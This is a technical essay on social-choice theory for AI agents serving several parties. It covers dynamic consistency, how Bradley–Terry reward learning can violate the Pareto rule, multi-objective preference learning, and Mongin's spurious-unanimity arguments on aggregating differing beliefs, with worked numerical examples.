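The repair makes the agent stick to the preferences it had at the start. Suppose a household robot serves Alice, with a discount factor of 0.9, and Bob, with a factor of 0.5. After ten steps, Bob has 0.3% of the weight. At the start, Bob would have had little reason to object, because he then valued rewards ten steps away at about a thousandth of immediate ones. But ten steps later he cares about the present as much as ever, and the robot almost ignores him. Economists call this a first-period dictatorship.

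Pitis considers this a strong case against relying on dynamic consistency over long periods, especially if the later "principals" are new generations. Choosing the best fixed habit instead, which for the procrastinator is to work every day, violates the Pareto principle, because playing once at the start raises the first day's total from 3.00 to 3.20 and harms nobody later.

Pitis proposes two compromises. The agent could reset its stored numbers every N steps, so the procrastinator would play once every N days. Or it could move each weight partway back towards its starting value at every step, which Pitis calls historical discounting. A parameter η sets how much of the past the agent keeps. At η = 1 it follows the full repair, and at η = 0 it resets at every step.

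In a numerical example, the procrastinator's preference shifts over ten days from constant play to playing once every ten days. With η = 1, it plays once and then works forever, ignoring the new preference. This plan is worth 3.200 by the first day's preferences. With η = 0, it plays for five days before settling into the new pattern, a plan worth 2.635 by the same measure. With η = 0.9, it plays once, works for 14 days and then plays every ten days. This plan takes later preferences into account and is worth 3.105, only about 3% less than the η = 1 plan.

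### When training reverses a unanimous preference

Developers of language models often learn a reward function from human judgements. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses, and developers fit a reward model to the comparisons and train the language model to score well on it. The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that someone prefers response a to response b is 1/(1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b))), where r is the reward. Fitting the model means minimising the sum over all comparisons of

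log(1 + e^−(r(winner) − r(loser))).

This loss is about 0.69 when the two rewards are equal. It approaches zero as the winner's lead grows and keeps increasing as the loser's lead grows.

*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) treats each principle that a response should satisfy, such as helpfulness or harmlessness, as a voter. The model is meant for methods like Constitutional AI, in which Anthropic uses a written list of principles to guide comparisons between responses. Each response is a point in space, and each voter prefers whichever response lies further along that voter's direction. The learned reward is Pareto-optimal if, whenever all the voters agree on how to rank two responses, it ranks them the same way. This is the weak Pareto rule applied to responses.

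If the voters agree about at least some pairs of points, a linear reward that obeys the rule for every possible pair must be a weighted sum of the voters' utility functions with nonnegative weights, as in the weak Pareto version of Harsanyi's theorem.

*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge et al., 2024) showed that a linear reward model can break the rule even when training finds the lowest possible loss. Hollender and Kraiczy give a smaller example with one voter and three responses, where the learned direction must have length 1. In one numerical version, the voter's direction is (0.5, 1) and the responses are a = (1, 0), b = (0, 0) and c = (−0.1, 0.1). The voter scores them 0.5, 0 and 0.05 respectively, so it prefers a to c and c to b. The direction with the lowest loss is about (0.998, 0.055), which gives them rewards of about 1.00, 0 and −0.09, so b ranks above c.

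| Comparison | Loss with the voter's direction | Loss with the trained direction |
|---|---|---|
| a over b | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| a over c | 0.51 | 0.29 |
| c over b | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| Total | 1.68 | 1.34 |

Because b and c are close together, no direction of length 1 can make their rewards differ by more than about 0.14, so their comparison has little effect on the total. Training improves the other two comparisons, whose points are farther apart, and worsens the one between b and c.

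When voters disagree, the same thing can happen without an explicit limit on length. If some prefer a to b and others prefer b to a, the total loss penalises a large difference between the two rewards in either direction, which has much the same effect as a limit.

Hollender and Kraiczy's general construction needs only four responses in this case. Suppose two-thirds of the votes go to the response with the larger first coordinate and one-third to the response with the larger second coordinate. The responses are at (0, 0), at (δ, δ) for a tiny δ, and at roughly (1.52, −2.04) and (1.88, −2.75). The two groups of voters disagree about every pair except the first two responses, where both prefer (δ, δ). Minimizing the loss puts the third and fourth responses about 0.52 and 0.88 above the first two, because the majority prefers them. The only linear reward that produces these numbers is approximately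 −x − y.

This reward has a weight of about −1 on each voter, so it ranks (δ, δ) below (0, 0). In these four responses, a gain on the first coordinate usually comes with a larger loss on the second, and the fitted reward matches the majority's votes by rewarding the loss. Three responses that don't lie on one line can't produce this failure, because a linear reward can assign them any three values.

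More flexible reward models don't remove the problem. For polynomials of any fixed degree d, Hollender and Kraiczy construct d(d + 1) + 2 responses (eight for degree 2) for which the lowest-loss polynomial is again close to −x − y. They prove a similar result for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two, provided the network's parameters are bounded. The results cover a wide class of loss functions, including Bradley–Terry.

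Hollender and Kraiczy tailor each example to a particular size of model, so a larger model might rank those responses correctly. The theorems also don't show how often real comparison data cause such reversals. They assume linear voters, which they call a simplification, and only conjecture that the result extends to deeper networks and to transformers, the architecture behind current language models.

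### Choosing the comparisons

Ge and colleagues avoid the problem by replacing the loss with a voting rule. Hollender and Kraiczy instead keep the loss and change the data. They prove that a linear reward is Pareto-optimal over the whole space if the comparisons cover all directions uniformly, have the same length, and come from at least two voters with different directions.

In that setting, a voter's loss for a reward vector of fixed length depends only on the angle between that vector and the voter's own. If the reward ranks some pair against all the voters, it can be tilted towards the direction they all prefer, without changing its length, so that its angle to every voter's vector shrinks. Every voter's loss then falls, so the original reward can't have had the lowest loss.

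Even if the comparisons cover all directions uniformly, the rule can still fail with two voters when comparisons in some directions are longer than in others. Developers can correct the lengths by rescaling each comparison before they compute the loss. Uniform coverage of directions is harder to achieve and may require reweighting the data or collecting more. Hollender and Kraiczy leave open how many comparisons a developer would need in practice. Even in the ideal case, the learned reward can contradict a majority of voters, though it can't contradict all of them.

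### Learning several rewards and choosing the weights later

A developer can also learn a separate reward for each objective and choose the weights afterwards. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, study a method in which a person compares two sequences of behaviour and says whether the first is better, the second is better, they are equally good, or they are incomparable. An answer of "incomparable" corresponds to the gaps of the unanimity agent in the previous section and shows where the objectives conflict. The number of objectives is known in advance. A self-driving car, for example, might have two, speed and safety.

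In their model, each answer has a score, and its probability is proportional to e raised to that score. The score for "first better" is half the sum of the first option's advantages on all the objectives. The score for "second better" is the negative of that, and the score for "equally good" is constant. The score for "incomparable" rises with how much the advantages differ across objectives, multiplied by the person's sensitivity to conflict.

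For example, suppose there are two objectives, the sensitivity is 0.5, and the constants for "equally good" and "incomparable" are 0.5 and 0. If the first option is ahead by 2 on both objectives, the person answers "first better" 73% of the time. If it is ahead by 2 on one and behind by 2 on the other, they answer "incomparable" 53% of the time.

The answers depend only on the sum of the advantages and on how much they differ, so they can't fully reveal the individual rewards. Comparisons with enough variety determine the sum exactly but the differences only up to a factor, since doubling every difference and halving the sensitivity gives the same answers. Swapping two objectives also leaves every answer unchanged, as do infinitely many rotations of the rewards when there are three or more objectives.

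A weight on the learned rewards therefore acts as a different weight on the true ones. Suppose there are two objectives, and the developer sets the sensitivity to twice its true value. A weight of 0.8 on the first learned reward then acts as a true weight of 0.65, or 0.35 if the objectives have been swapped. Both true weights are positive in either case, so a policy that maximizes the weighted sum of learned rewards is also Pareto-optimal for the true objectives. But the developer can only obtain true weights between 0.25 and 0.75, which excludes some Pareto-optimal policies, in addition to any that no weighted sum would select.

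With three objectives, the guarantee holds for weights within a distance of about 0.41 from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). Outside that range, a true weight can be negative. Suppose the sensitivity is exactly right and the developer puts all the weight on the first learned reward. In the worst case, a rotation turns this into true weights of −1/3, 2/3 and 2/3, and the resulting policy works against the first objective. Drago and colleagues show that even then, no other policy can be better on all three objectives by more than a quarter of the largest range of any objective. If the developer sets the sensitivity at twice its true value, the worst-case true weights become 0, 1/2 and 1/2, but the weights then cover a narrower range of trade-offs.

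Equal weights always give the right policy for the sum of the true rewards, whatever the number of objectives. This follows partly from the model's assumption that a person's clear preferences depend on an unweighted sum of the objectives, which fixes their units so that one unit of each counts equally.

The guarantees assume that each reward is linear in features the developer already knows, and that the learned model exactly reproduces the probabilities of the person's answers. Training may not achieve that exact match. Drago and colleagues prove that with two or more objectives, no model with the properties they require has a convex loss, so training can settle on a solution that is better than those nearby but not the best overall. They give an efficient method for finding the best overall solution for two objectives, but leave the case of three open.

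## What if the parties agree on an option but for opposite reasons?

Harsanyi assumes that everyone uses the same probabilities, but people who share an adviser or sit on one committee often don't. When their beliefs differ, two of them can prefer the same option because each thinks the other is wrong about where it will lead.

### Beliefs that belong to a person

The statistician Leonard Savage set out the standard theory of such beliefs in 1954. In it, people choose between acts, and an act assigns a consequence to every possible state of the world. For example, leaving the umbrella at home yields "wet" if it rains and "dry" if it doesn't. Savage proved that if a person's preferences between acts satisfy his axioms, the person has exactly one probability for every event and a utility function over consequences that is unique up to the choice of zero and unit. These probabilities are subjective,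 meaning that they measure how confident this person is, and another rational person may have different ones.

The Pareto rules then come in two forms. Under the ex ante rule, an agent respects shared preferences between acts, before anyone knows which state is true, and under the ex post rule it respects shared preferences between consequences. Mongin and Pivato point out that economists treat Savage's framework as canonical and that Harsanyi's theorem extends badly to it. They see this as a challenge to any use of the theorem, not only to its use in defence of utilitarianism.

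### Two acts and a prize

Suppose Ann and Bob both want a prize that only one of them can have. Let E be the event that a certain horse wins a race, c the consequence that Ann gets the prize, and c′ the consequence that Bob gets it. Act a gives the prize to Ann if E happens and to Bob otherwise. Act b does the reverse. Ann is confident that the horse will win, and Bob is confident that it will lose.

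| | Ann | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of E | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Utility of c | 1 | 0 |
| Utility of c′ | 0 | 1 |
| Expected utility of a | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Expected utility of b | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Ann thinks E is likely and wants c, while Bob thinks E is unlikely and wants c′. Both prefer a by a wide margin, so weak Pareto requires the agent to prefer it too. The example comes from Mongin's *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2015), written in 1997. He calls such agreement spurious unanimity because the reasons behind it conflict.

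Now suppose the agent has its own probability q for E and puts a weight of w on Ann's utility and 1 − w on Bob's. It values c at w and c′ at 1 − w, so a is worth qw + (1 − q)(1 − w) and b is worth q(1 − w) + (1 − q)w. The first minus the second is

(2q − 1)(2w − 1).

This difference is positive only if q and w are both above one half or both below it, so the agent must lean towards the same person on the facts and on the values. If it thinks Ann is slightly more likely to be right about the horse (q = 0.6) but that Bob deserves the prize slightly more (w = 0.4), the difference is −0.04 and it picks b, which both of them like less. If it gives Ann and Bob equal weight on either question, it is indifferent.

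The indifference makes sense because Ann and Bob together expect 1.8 from act a, but only one of them will get the prize, so their actual total is always 1.

Small disagreements are enough. Suppose Ann gives some event F a probability of 0.6 and Bob gives it 0.5. Both think a spinner has a 90% chance of landing on red, independently of F. Let E be the event that F happens and the spinner lands on red. Ann gives E a probability of 0.54 and Bob gives it 0.45, so she thinks E is more likely than not, he thinks it is less likely than not, and both prefer a. Savage's axioms imply that people can divide events this finely. Mongin therefore concludes that any difference in beliefs, together with one pair of consequences that two people rank in opposite ways, produces infinitely many cases of spurious unanimity.

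### The general impossibility

The conflict extends beyond a single pair of acts. In *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making*, Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979) looked for a procedure that forms a group's beliefs from its members' beliefs alone and its values from their values alone. They required the group to adopt any belief that all its members share and to reach Pareto-optimal decisions. Only procedures that are dictatorial about beliefs satisfy these conditions, meaning that the group adopts one member's probabilities.

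In 1989, Seidenfeld, Kadane and Schervish proved a two-person result about agents that respect shared preferences between acts, without requiring beliefs and values to be combined separately. Mongin's *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation* (1995) extended results of this kind to larger groups in Savage's framework.

The proof is short if acts can yield lotteries, as in the framework of Anscombe and Aumann. The version for two people below simplifies one that Mongin gives in *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts*. Choose a reference lottery and set everyone's utility for it to 0. Harsanyi's theorem still applies to acts, because acts have mixtures, so the agent's expected utility is w1 times Ann's plus w2 times Bob's, where each of them uses their own probabilities p1 and p2 for E. Consider the act that yields a lottery R if E happens and the reference lottery otherwise. If u0 is the agent's utility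 function over consequences, then

q·u0(R) = w1·p1·u1(R) + w2·p2·u2(R).

An act that yields R in every state gives a second equation, u0(R) = w1·u1(R) + w2·u2(R). Multiplying it by q and subtracting the first leaves

w1·(q − p1)·u1(R) + w2·(q − p2)·u2(R) = 0

for every lottery R. Unless one utility function is a multiple of the other, this can hold only if both coefficients are zero. If both weights were nonzero, q would equal both p1 and p2, which is impossible when Ann and Bob disagree. So one of the weights is zero, and the agent has the other person's probabilities and, up to the choice of unit, the same utility function or its exact opposite.

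Pareto indifference alone allows the agent to reverse one person's preferences. Weak Pareto rules this out, so the agent must copy one person in full, and economists call that person a dictator. Strong Pareto rules out copying too, so no agent can satisfy it. When Ann is indifferent and Bob is not, strong Pareto requires the agent to follow Bob's preference, but an agent that copies Ann would be indifferent.

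The proof requires that Ann and Bob disagree about some event and that neither utility function is a rescaling of the other or of its opposite. With only two consequences, Ann's and Bob's utilities are exact opposites, so the second condition fails. Adding a third consequence, such as sharing the prize, which is worth 0.6 to each, restores it.

Larger groups need stronger conditions. Either the utility functions must be independent, which also makes Harsanyi's weights unique, or the probabilities must be independent in a similar sense. If the utility functions are independent, the agent must copy one member's beliefs, and if the probabilities are independent, it must copy one member's utilities. When both conditions hold, one member is a complete dictator, determining both the agent's beliefs and its utilities.

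Without them, real compromises can exist. For example, suppose Ann and Cara have the same utility function u, and Bob and Dan have the same utility function v. Ann gives E a probability of 0.9 and Cara gives it 0.1, while Bob gives it 0.3 and Dan gives it 0.7. The two probabilities in each pair average to 0.5, so an agent that gives E a probability of 0.5 and maximises the expected value of u + v ranks acts exactly as the sum of the four people's expected utilities does. This agent obeys strong Pareto but shares neither its beliefs nor its utilities with any of the four.

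### Letting values depend on the facts

An agent could also maximise the sum of Ann's and Bob's expected utilities, each calculated from that person's own beliefs. It scores a at 1.8 and b at 0.2, and it never violates a Pareto rule. But it values giving the prize to Ann at 0.9 if the horse wins and at 0.1 if the horse loses. Its utility function is state-dependent, because the value it attaches to a consequence changes with facts outside that consequence.

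State-dependent utility is sometimes reasonable. In the standard example, few people value money equally whether they live or die. Mongin shows that the impossibility disappears if utilities may depend on the state in any way, but he doesn't regard this as much of a solution, because the agent's preferences then no longer determine its probabilities. We could describe the agent above as giving E a probability of 0.5 or of 0.9, provided we adjust how much it values each consequence in each state.

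Economists have proposed ways to recover the probabilities, for instance by also asking what a person would prefer if their beliefs were different. When Mongin adds one of these methods, much of the impossibility returns, but separately for each state. With two people, and apart from technical exceptions, in each state either the agent must have one person's probability for that state or everyone's utilities must coincide there. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane also found very restrictive conditions for a compromise between two people in *Shared Preferences and State-Dependent Utilities* (1991).

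Someone who wants a single agent with fixed beliefs and fixed values must therefore allow it to overrule some unanimous preferences between acts. According to Mongin, most writers accept this and give up the ex ante Pareto principle. They usually argue that the axioms of expected utility are indispensable because rationality requires them. Mongin notes that they must still explain why requirements on individuals should also apply to an observer who combines their views. His own argument against the Pareto principle doesn't depend on the observer maximising expected utility.

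### A bridge between two countries

In Mongin's example, a poor country, L, has old craft traditions, simple farming that does little damage to the environment, and a peaceful society. Its neighbour, T, is growing fast and has given up much of its own tradition to do so. An international organisation is willing to pay for a bridge between them once the people of L agree.

One group in L expects the bridge to bring in so many products, people and techniques from T that a way of life it considers backward will disappear. The other group treasures that way of life and expects the bridge only to make life a little more convenient, because it thinks L is too small to interest T's businessmen. Everyone in L therefore wants the bridge, but Mongin claims that this agreement carries no normative weight and that the organisation shouldn't use it to justify building the bridge.

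He first separates the Pareto principle from ideas that make it appealing. One is democracy, but a vote is a decision rather than a preference, and people often vote for a candidate they don't prefer. Another is that people's tastes should count, but a taste for reading doesn't give people a claim to money for libraries, even if everyone shares it. A third is that an option is better if it makes everyone better off. Mongin takes this last idea seriously, but people can prefer things that don't benefit them, such as smoking.

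What remains is a principle about preferences, which he thinks can be defended only if it satisfies three conditions:

- The observer must have reasons for ranking the preferred option higher.
- People's preferences are not, taken by themselves, such reasons.
- The observer's reasons come only from the people's preferences and from the people's own reasons for them.

If the people have the same reasons, the observer can adopt them. In L, their reasons are opposed, and the third condition leaves the observer no principle for choosing between them. Mongin concludes that the observer's deliberation reaches no result, not that the observer should oppose the bridge. He doesn't assume that anyone in L is confused or irrational, since each group can defend its preference from its own beliefs and values.

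### Do the reasons cancel out?

A critic can question whether conflicting reasons amount to no reason at all. Ann's beliefs and values together favour act a, and so do Bob's. If the agent treats each person's beliefs and values as a package and isn't sure which package is right, a scores 0.9 either way. The conflict matters only if the agent can separate the beliefs from the values, as in the table.

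| Probability taken from | Utility taken from | Act a | Act b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Ann | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Ann | Bob | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Bob | Ann | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Bob | Bob | 0.9 | 0.1 |

There is a good case for separating the question of whether the horse will win from the question of who should get the prize. The two are unrelated, so an expert on horses is no more likely than anyone else to be right about the prize. Someone could be right about the race and wrong about the prize, and in both rows of the table where this happens, the act that Ann and Bob reject is better.

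Mongin makes a related point in *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts*. Defenders of the Pareto principle usually argue that people are sovereign over their values, so nobody else should scrutinise those values. He finds no concept of factual judgement that would support the same argument, because logic and evidence can show factual judgements to be wrong. A preference between acts depends on both values and factual judgements, so a rule that protects the preference from scrutiny also protects the factual judgements behind it.

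Some agreements look bad whichever side is right. *Philippe Mongin 1950–2020*, an obituary by Fleurbaey (2020), illustrates the term with two sides that agree to go to war because both are confident of winning. Suppose victory is worth 1 to each side, defeat −2 and peace 0, and each side thinks it has an 80% chance of winning. Each expects 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 from war. But one side will win and the other will lose, so the total is −1 whatever probabilities an observer assigns. In the horse race, overruling the agreement would change who is likely to get the prize but not the total.

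This difference suggests a defence of respecting agreement whatever its reasons, at least in cases like the race. If Ann and Bob choose the agent themselves, neither will want one that overrules them. An agent that tosses a coin between a and b gives each of them 0.5 by their own estimate, instead of the 0.9 they could both have had. An observer who thinks the horse's chances are even can tell them that one will be disappointed, but they already know that. They can reasonably ask why the observer's opinion should decide how they share their own prize.

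Mongin's argument is compatible with part of this reply. He allows that an election can be legitimate even if the voters backed the winner for conflicting reasons, because the right to decide doesn't depend on unanimous preferences. So if the people of L vote for the bridge, his argument gives nobody else a right to stop it. But he denies that their agreement is evidence that the bridge is a good idea. An agent that carries out its clients' joint instructions can accept this and still build the bridge. An agent that has to judge what is best for them, or for descendants who didn't vote, can't rely on the agreement in the same way.

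An agent that respects all agreements also needs much less information. Mongin imagines an insurer who consults a panel of experts about a new policy but doesn't know how to find out their probabilities. The insurer can still ask which versions of the policy they prefer, and the ex ante rule requires only those preferences.

### Agreement on both beliefs and values

One fix, which Mongin considers, is to require the agent to follow a shared preference if and only if the parties also agree on the probability and utility rankings behind it. In the race, this rule doesn't constrain the agent, because Ann and Bob disagree on both rankings.

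Restricting the Pareto principle to genuine agreements avoids the impossibility. The proofs for Savage's framework apply the principle to at least one genuine agreement and at least one spurious one, so they fail once the spurious cases are excluded. An agent can satisfy the restricted principle and maximise expected utility without copying any one party. Later authors have proposed other restrictions, but Mongin rejects his own because he thinks even genuine agreement can mislead.

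His argument starts from the fact that, under the restricted rule, the agent must accept unanimous judgements of probability. Suppose everyone prefers c to c′, so the agent must too. We can set everyone's utility for c to 1 and for c′ to 0. For each person, the expected utility of a bet that yields c if E happens and c′ otherwise is then the probability they give E. If everyone thinks E more likely than not, they all prefer this bet to the reverse one, and for the same reasons. The agent must prefer it too, so if it maximises expected utility, it must also think E more likely than not.

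Mongin then describes an urn with many black balls and a few white ones. Suppose one ball in ten is white. Ann and Bob each draw a ball, look at it in private and put it back. Let E be the event that they draw an even number of white balls, that is, none or two. Someone who drew a black ball gives E a probability of 0.9, because E then happens if the other ball is also black. Someone who drew a white ball gives it 0.1.

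The agent sees neither ball and asks Ann and Bob each whether E is more likely than not. Both answer no. Only a person holding a white ball would give this answer, so the agent can be sure that both balls are white and that E is true. But Ann and Bob each give E a probability of 0.1, so any weighted average of their probabilities, a popular way to combine experts' opinions, is also 0.1.

Ann and Bob would surely want the agent to ignore their agreement, since they would answer differently if they knew what it knows. The example works only because they have different private information, the agent can infer that information from their answers, and they haven't told each other their answers. Once they share them, each learns that the other drew a white ball, both change their answer to yes, and the agent can safely follow them.

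Mongin conjectures that in more complicated cases no fixed number of such exchanges would be enough, and that only an unlimited exchange would make unanimous probabilities safe to follow. He relates this to Robert Aumann's 1976 result that if two people start from the same probabilities, and their updated probabilities are common knowledge between them, those updated probabilities must be equal. The urn example is therefore an objection to trusting unanimous beliefs that people formed separately, but not to a rule that applies only after everyone has shared their evidence. It also doesn't concern people who disagree because they started from different probabilities.

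### The cynics and the sentimentalists

Mongin doesn't think uncertainty is essential to his argument. In a second version of the bridge example, everyone knows for certain that the bridge will end the traditional way of life and make life more convenient for the poor. The cynics want the first consequence and would rather avoid the second, because poor people who become better off may make political demands that the cynics find disruptive. The sentimentalists want the second and regret the first. Each group cares more about the consequence it likes, so both support the bridge.

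Suppose the cynics value the end of tradition at 3 and the convenience at −1, while the sentimentalists value the end of tradition at −1 and the convenience at 3. Both groups then value the bridge at 2. Mongin argues that an observer still has to decide whether the two consequences are good or bad on balance, and that the Pareto principle doesn't help with that decision. In his view, an observer who favours the bridge must have sided with one of the groups.

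This version applies more widely than the impossibility result, because it holds even if everyone uses the same probabilities. If it succeeds, it undermines a premise of Harsanyi's original theorem. But it is harder to accept. An agent that puts a weight of w on the cynics values the end of tradition at 4w − 1 and the convenience at 3 − 4w. These add up to 2 for any w, so the agent favors the bridge without having to side with either group. To reject the bridge, it would have to adopt the sentimentalists' view of tradition and the cynics' view of convenience, so that each consequence counts as −1.

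Selling a piano has the same structure. The buyer and seller agree to the trade, but each would rather have both the piano and the money. If conflicting reasons make an agreement count for nothing, then the agreement behind nearly every sale counts for nothing. Mongin could reply that a sale is good because it makes both people better off, but that is the welfare principle he set aside earlier. The reply would also apply to the bridge if each group's values describe what is good for its own members.

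So the argument depends on whether the values are claims about what is good for L or descriptions of what each group wants. If they are claims, the cynics could be right that tradition is worthless but wrong about the poor, and the truth could combine parts of both views, as it can in the horse race. If they are descriptions, there is no such truth, and the unanimous preference for the bridge seems enough.

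### Judging only after the facts are in

Peter Hammond and other welfare economists proposed the best-known alternative to the ex ante rule. Their approach respects agreement about consequences but not about acts. The agent has one probability function and builds one utility function from the parties' utilities. In the insurer's case, this means learning to estimate the experts' probabilities and utilities separately, combining each set, and then maximising expected utility. In the horse race, the agent uses the formula (2q − 1)(2w − 1) and gives no weight to Ann and Bob's shared preference for a.

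Mongin objects that this approach leaves open where the agent's probabilities should come from, beyond the vague advice to take all relevant information into account. He also disputes the claim, sometimes made by its defenders, that it needs less information because the agent can ignore preferences between acts. In the urn example, the agent can infer Ann's and Bob's probabilities from those preferences, and then learn from them for certain that E has happened.

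A deeper objection concerns the line between acts and consequences. Mongin credits it to several critics, including Broome (1990) in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*. No consequence is really final, because each one leads to further uncertain results. If we describe the consequence of the bridge as "more trade with T", everyone in L prefers it, and the ex post rule requires the agent to respect that preference. If we also describe what the trade will lead to, the two groups disagree again, just as they did about the bridge. Whether their agreement counts therefore depends on where we stop the description.

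*The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts* similarly argues that value judgements about consequences contain judgements about facts. People regard a hole in the ozone layer as bad because of scientific facts they believe, and a large fortune loses its appeal for someone who knows they will die tomorrow.

A defender can answer that the agent should describe consequences in enough detail to cover everything that matters to anyone. That works in principle, but nobody can write such a description for a bridge. In his 1997 paper, Mongin calls the objection powerful. In the paper on experts, he concludes that the foundations of the ex post approach are shaky but more solid than those of the ex ante approach, which he considers simply flawed.

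### One agent with several candidates

Much of this difficulty disappears if the candidates are hypotheses about one person's values, or objectives of one system. A doctor who is unsure what a patient wanted uses the same probabilities of a treatment working to evaluate every hypothesis. In the race, an agent that gives E a probability of 0.9 scores act a at 0.9 on the first utility function and at 0.1 on the second, so the candidates disagree about a. In the impossibility proof, q, p1 and p2 are then all equal, so every coefficient is zero and Harsanyi's weighted sum is available again.

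Different beliefs can still affect the evidence about a patient's values. Suppose the doctor learns that the patient once preferred act a to act b. Patients like Ann and patients like Bob would both have that preference, although they want opposite things. An agent that infers values from choices therefore has to estimate the chooser's beliefs at the same time. Savage's theorem implies that a complete record of someone's preferences between acts would separate their beliefs from their values, provided that their values don't depend on the state, but a few observed choices may not.

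The agent that adds up expected utilities also looks better in this setting. Suppose a sealed letter may ask for every possible treatment, and call that event E. Act a is to follow the letter by performing surgery if E occurs and giving palliative care otherwise. If E occurs, the doctor will be 90% sure that the patient cared most about living long. Otherwise, the doctor will be 90% sure that the patient cared most about avoiding pain. With utilities of 0 and 1 as before, following the letter has expected utility 0.9, however likely E is, and doing the opposite has expected utility 0.1. The value of surgery depends on the state here too, but the doctor has a single set of beliefs, and the value changes because the letter is evidence about what the patient wanted.

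The example of the cynics and the sentimentalists does not depend on disagreement about facts, so it applies unchanged to a single agent. Suppose the doctor is considering moving the patient to a hospice near his sister. On one hypothesis, the patient loved his sister and was mildly attached to his present nurses. On the other, he had quarrelled with his sister but disliked the nurses much more. Both hypotheses favour the move, for opposite reasons, and if one of them is true, the doctor can act on their agreement without knowing which. But the patient may instead have quarrelled with his sister and been fond of the nurses. If the evidence about the sister and the evidence about the nurses come from different sources, the doctor has little reason to exclude this third hypothesis, and once it is included, the candidates no longer agree.

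## Which kinds of agreement can still be respected when beliefs differ?

An agent with one set of beliefs and one set of values can't follow every shared preference between acts unless it copies one of the parties. Economists have therefore narrowed the Pareto rule to agreements that seem trustworthy. They define these agreements differently, and the definition affects what the agent may want and believe.

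### When everyone accepts the probabilities

Two gentlemen agree to fight a duel. Each assigns a utility of 1 to winning, 0 to not fighting and −5 to losing, which would kill him. Each is 85% sure that he will win, so his expected utility from the duel is 0.85 − 0.75 = 0.1 and he prefers to fight. In *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004) argue that society can't use the men's agreement to justify the duel, because the agreement depends on contradictory beliefs. They don't claim that the duel should not take place. If an agent gives the men's utilities equal weight, the duel is worth −2 whoever wins. Even if the agent accepts the first man's estimate of his chances, it prefers the duel only if it puts more than about 98% of the weight on his utility.

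Their rule covers only acts for which all the parties agree on the probability of every outcome. If all the parties are indifferent between two such acts, the agent must be too. The rule doesn't apply to the duel. It also doesn't apply to acts a and b in the horse race, because Ann gives E a probability of 0.9 and Bob gives it 0.1.

This restricted Pareto condition holds if and only if the agent's utility function is a weighted sum of the parties' utility functions and its probabilities are a weighted sum of theirs whose weights add up to 1. The weights on utilities can differ from the weights on beliefs, so the agent can trust Ann more about horses and still favour Bob for the prize.

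The result for utilities follows from Harsanyi's theorem, since acts with agreed probabilities work like lotteries. The result for beliefs is more surprising, because the condition applies only to events whose probabilities the parties agree on. Suppose Ann and Bob both give some event a probability of one half. They are then indifferent between a bet that gives x if the event happens and y if it doesn't, and the same bet with x and y swapped. The agent must be indifferent too, so unless it values x and y equally, it must also give the event a probability of one half.

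Suppose Ann and Bob each think events F and G are equally likely, but the agent thinks F is more likely than G. Everyone can divide events as finely as they like, so there is an event H whose probability, for each of the three, is the average of their probability for F and their probability that G doesn't happen. Ann and Bob both give H probability one half and the agent gives it more, which contradicts the previous step. The agent's probability for an event therefore depends only on Ann's and Bob's probabilities for it. A similar argument shows that this dependence is linear.

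An agent that gives E a probability of 0.5, halfway between Ann's and Bob's, must therefore average their probabilities for every event. If Ann gives rain a probability of 0.8 and Bob gives it 0.4, the agent must give it 0.6. The basic theorem allows negative weights, so it would allow the agent to give E a probability of 0.95. Further unanimity conditions, which Harsanyi and Mongin had already worked out, make the weights non-negative. If v is then the weight on Ann's beliefs and w the weight on her utility, the agent's expected utility for act a minus that for act b is 0.8 × (2v − 1) × (2w − 1).

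Agreed probabilities can still mislead, as in Mongin's urn, and the restricted rule would make the agent adopt them there too.

Averaging probabilities also conflicts with Bayes' rule. Suppose news arrives that everyone considers twice as likely if the horse will win as if it will lose. Ann's probability of a win rises from 0.9 to 0.95 and Bob's from 0.1 to 0.18, so their average rises from 0.5 to 0.56. But an agent that started at 0.5 and applied Bayes' rule would move to 0.67. *Fully Bayesian Aggregation* (Dietrich 2021) shows that, under mild conditions, a group's preferences can follow both expected utility and Bayes' rule only if the group adds up utilities and combines beliefs geometrically. With equal weights, this means multiplying the two parties' probabilities for each state, taking the square root and rescaling the results to add up to 1. This gives 0.5 before the news and 0.67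 after it.

However, geometric averaging can change a probability that everyone agrees on. Suppose Ann gives three horses probabilities of winning of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, while Bob gives them 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. The square roots of the products are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.2, which sum to 0.9, so the agent gives the first horse 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, although both parties give it 0.5. An agent that combines beliefs by a fixed rule every day must therefore give up either the restricted Pareto condition or consistent updating.

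### When one shared belief would justify the deal

People who disagree about probabilities often make sensible deals. Agnes has an idea for a company that would make a $10 million profit if it succeeded and lose a $1 million investment if it failed. She thinks it has a 90% chance of success but won't risk her own money. Barry, an investor who thinks the chance is only 30%, offers to put up the $1 million in return for half the profit. His expected gain, by his own estimate, is 0.3 × $5 million − 0.7 × $1 million = $800,000. Agnes gains $5 million if the company succeeds and loses nothing if it fails.

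Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, designed a rule that approves this deal but not a pure bet. One act dominates another if it meets two conditions:

- Everyone whose outcome the choice can affect strictly prefers it, judging by their own beliefs.
- There is at least one probability function under which all of them would prefer it.

Nobody needs to hold the shared belief. Barry breaks even at a one in six chance of success, so any higher probability would make both him and Agnes want the deal. The race fails the second condition because no shared probability for E would make both Ann and Bob prefer b. Bob would prefer b only if the probability were above one half, Ann only if it were below, and at exactly one half both would be indifferent.

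The rule gives the agent only a list of approved changes, not a utility function or beliefs. But its second condition can be restated using Harsanyi's weights. A shared belief exists exactly when, for every way of weighting the affected parties, there is some state in which the weighted sum of their utilities is higher under the new act.

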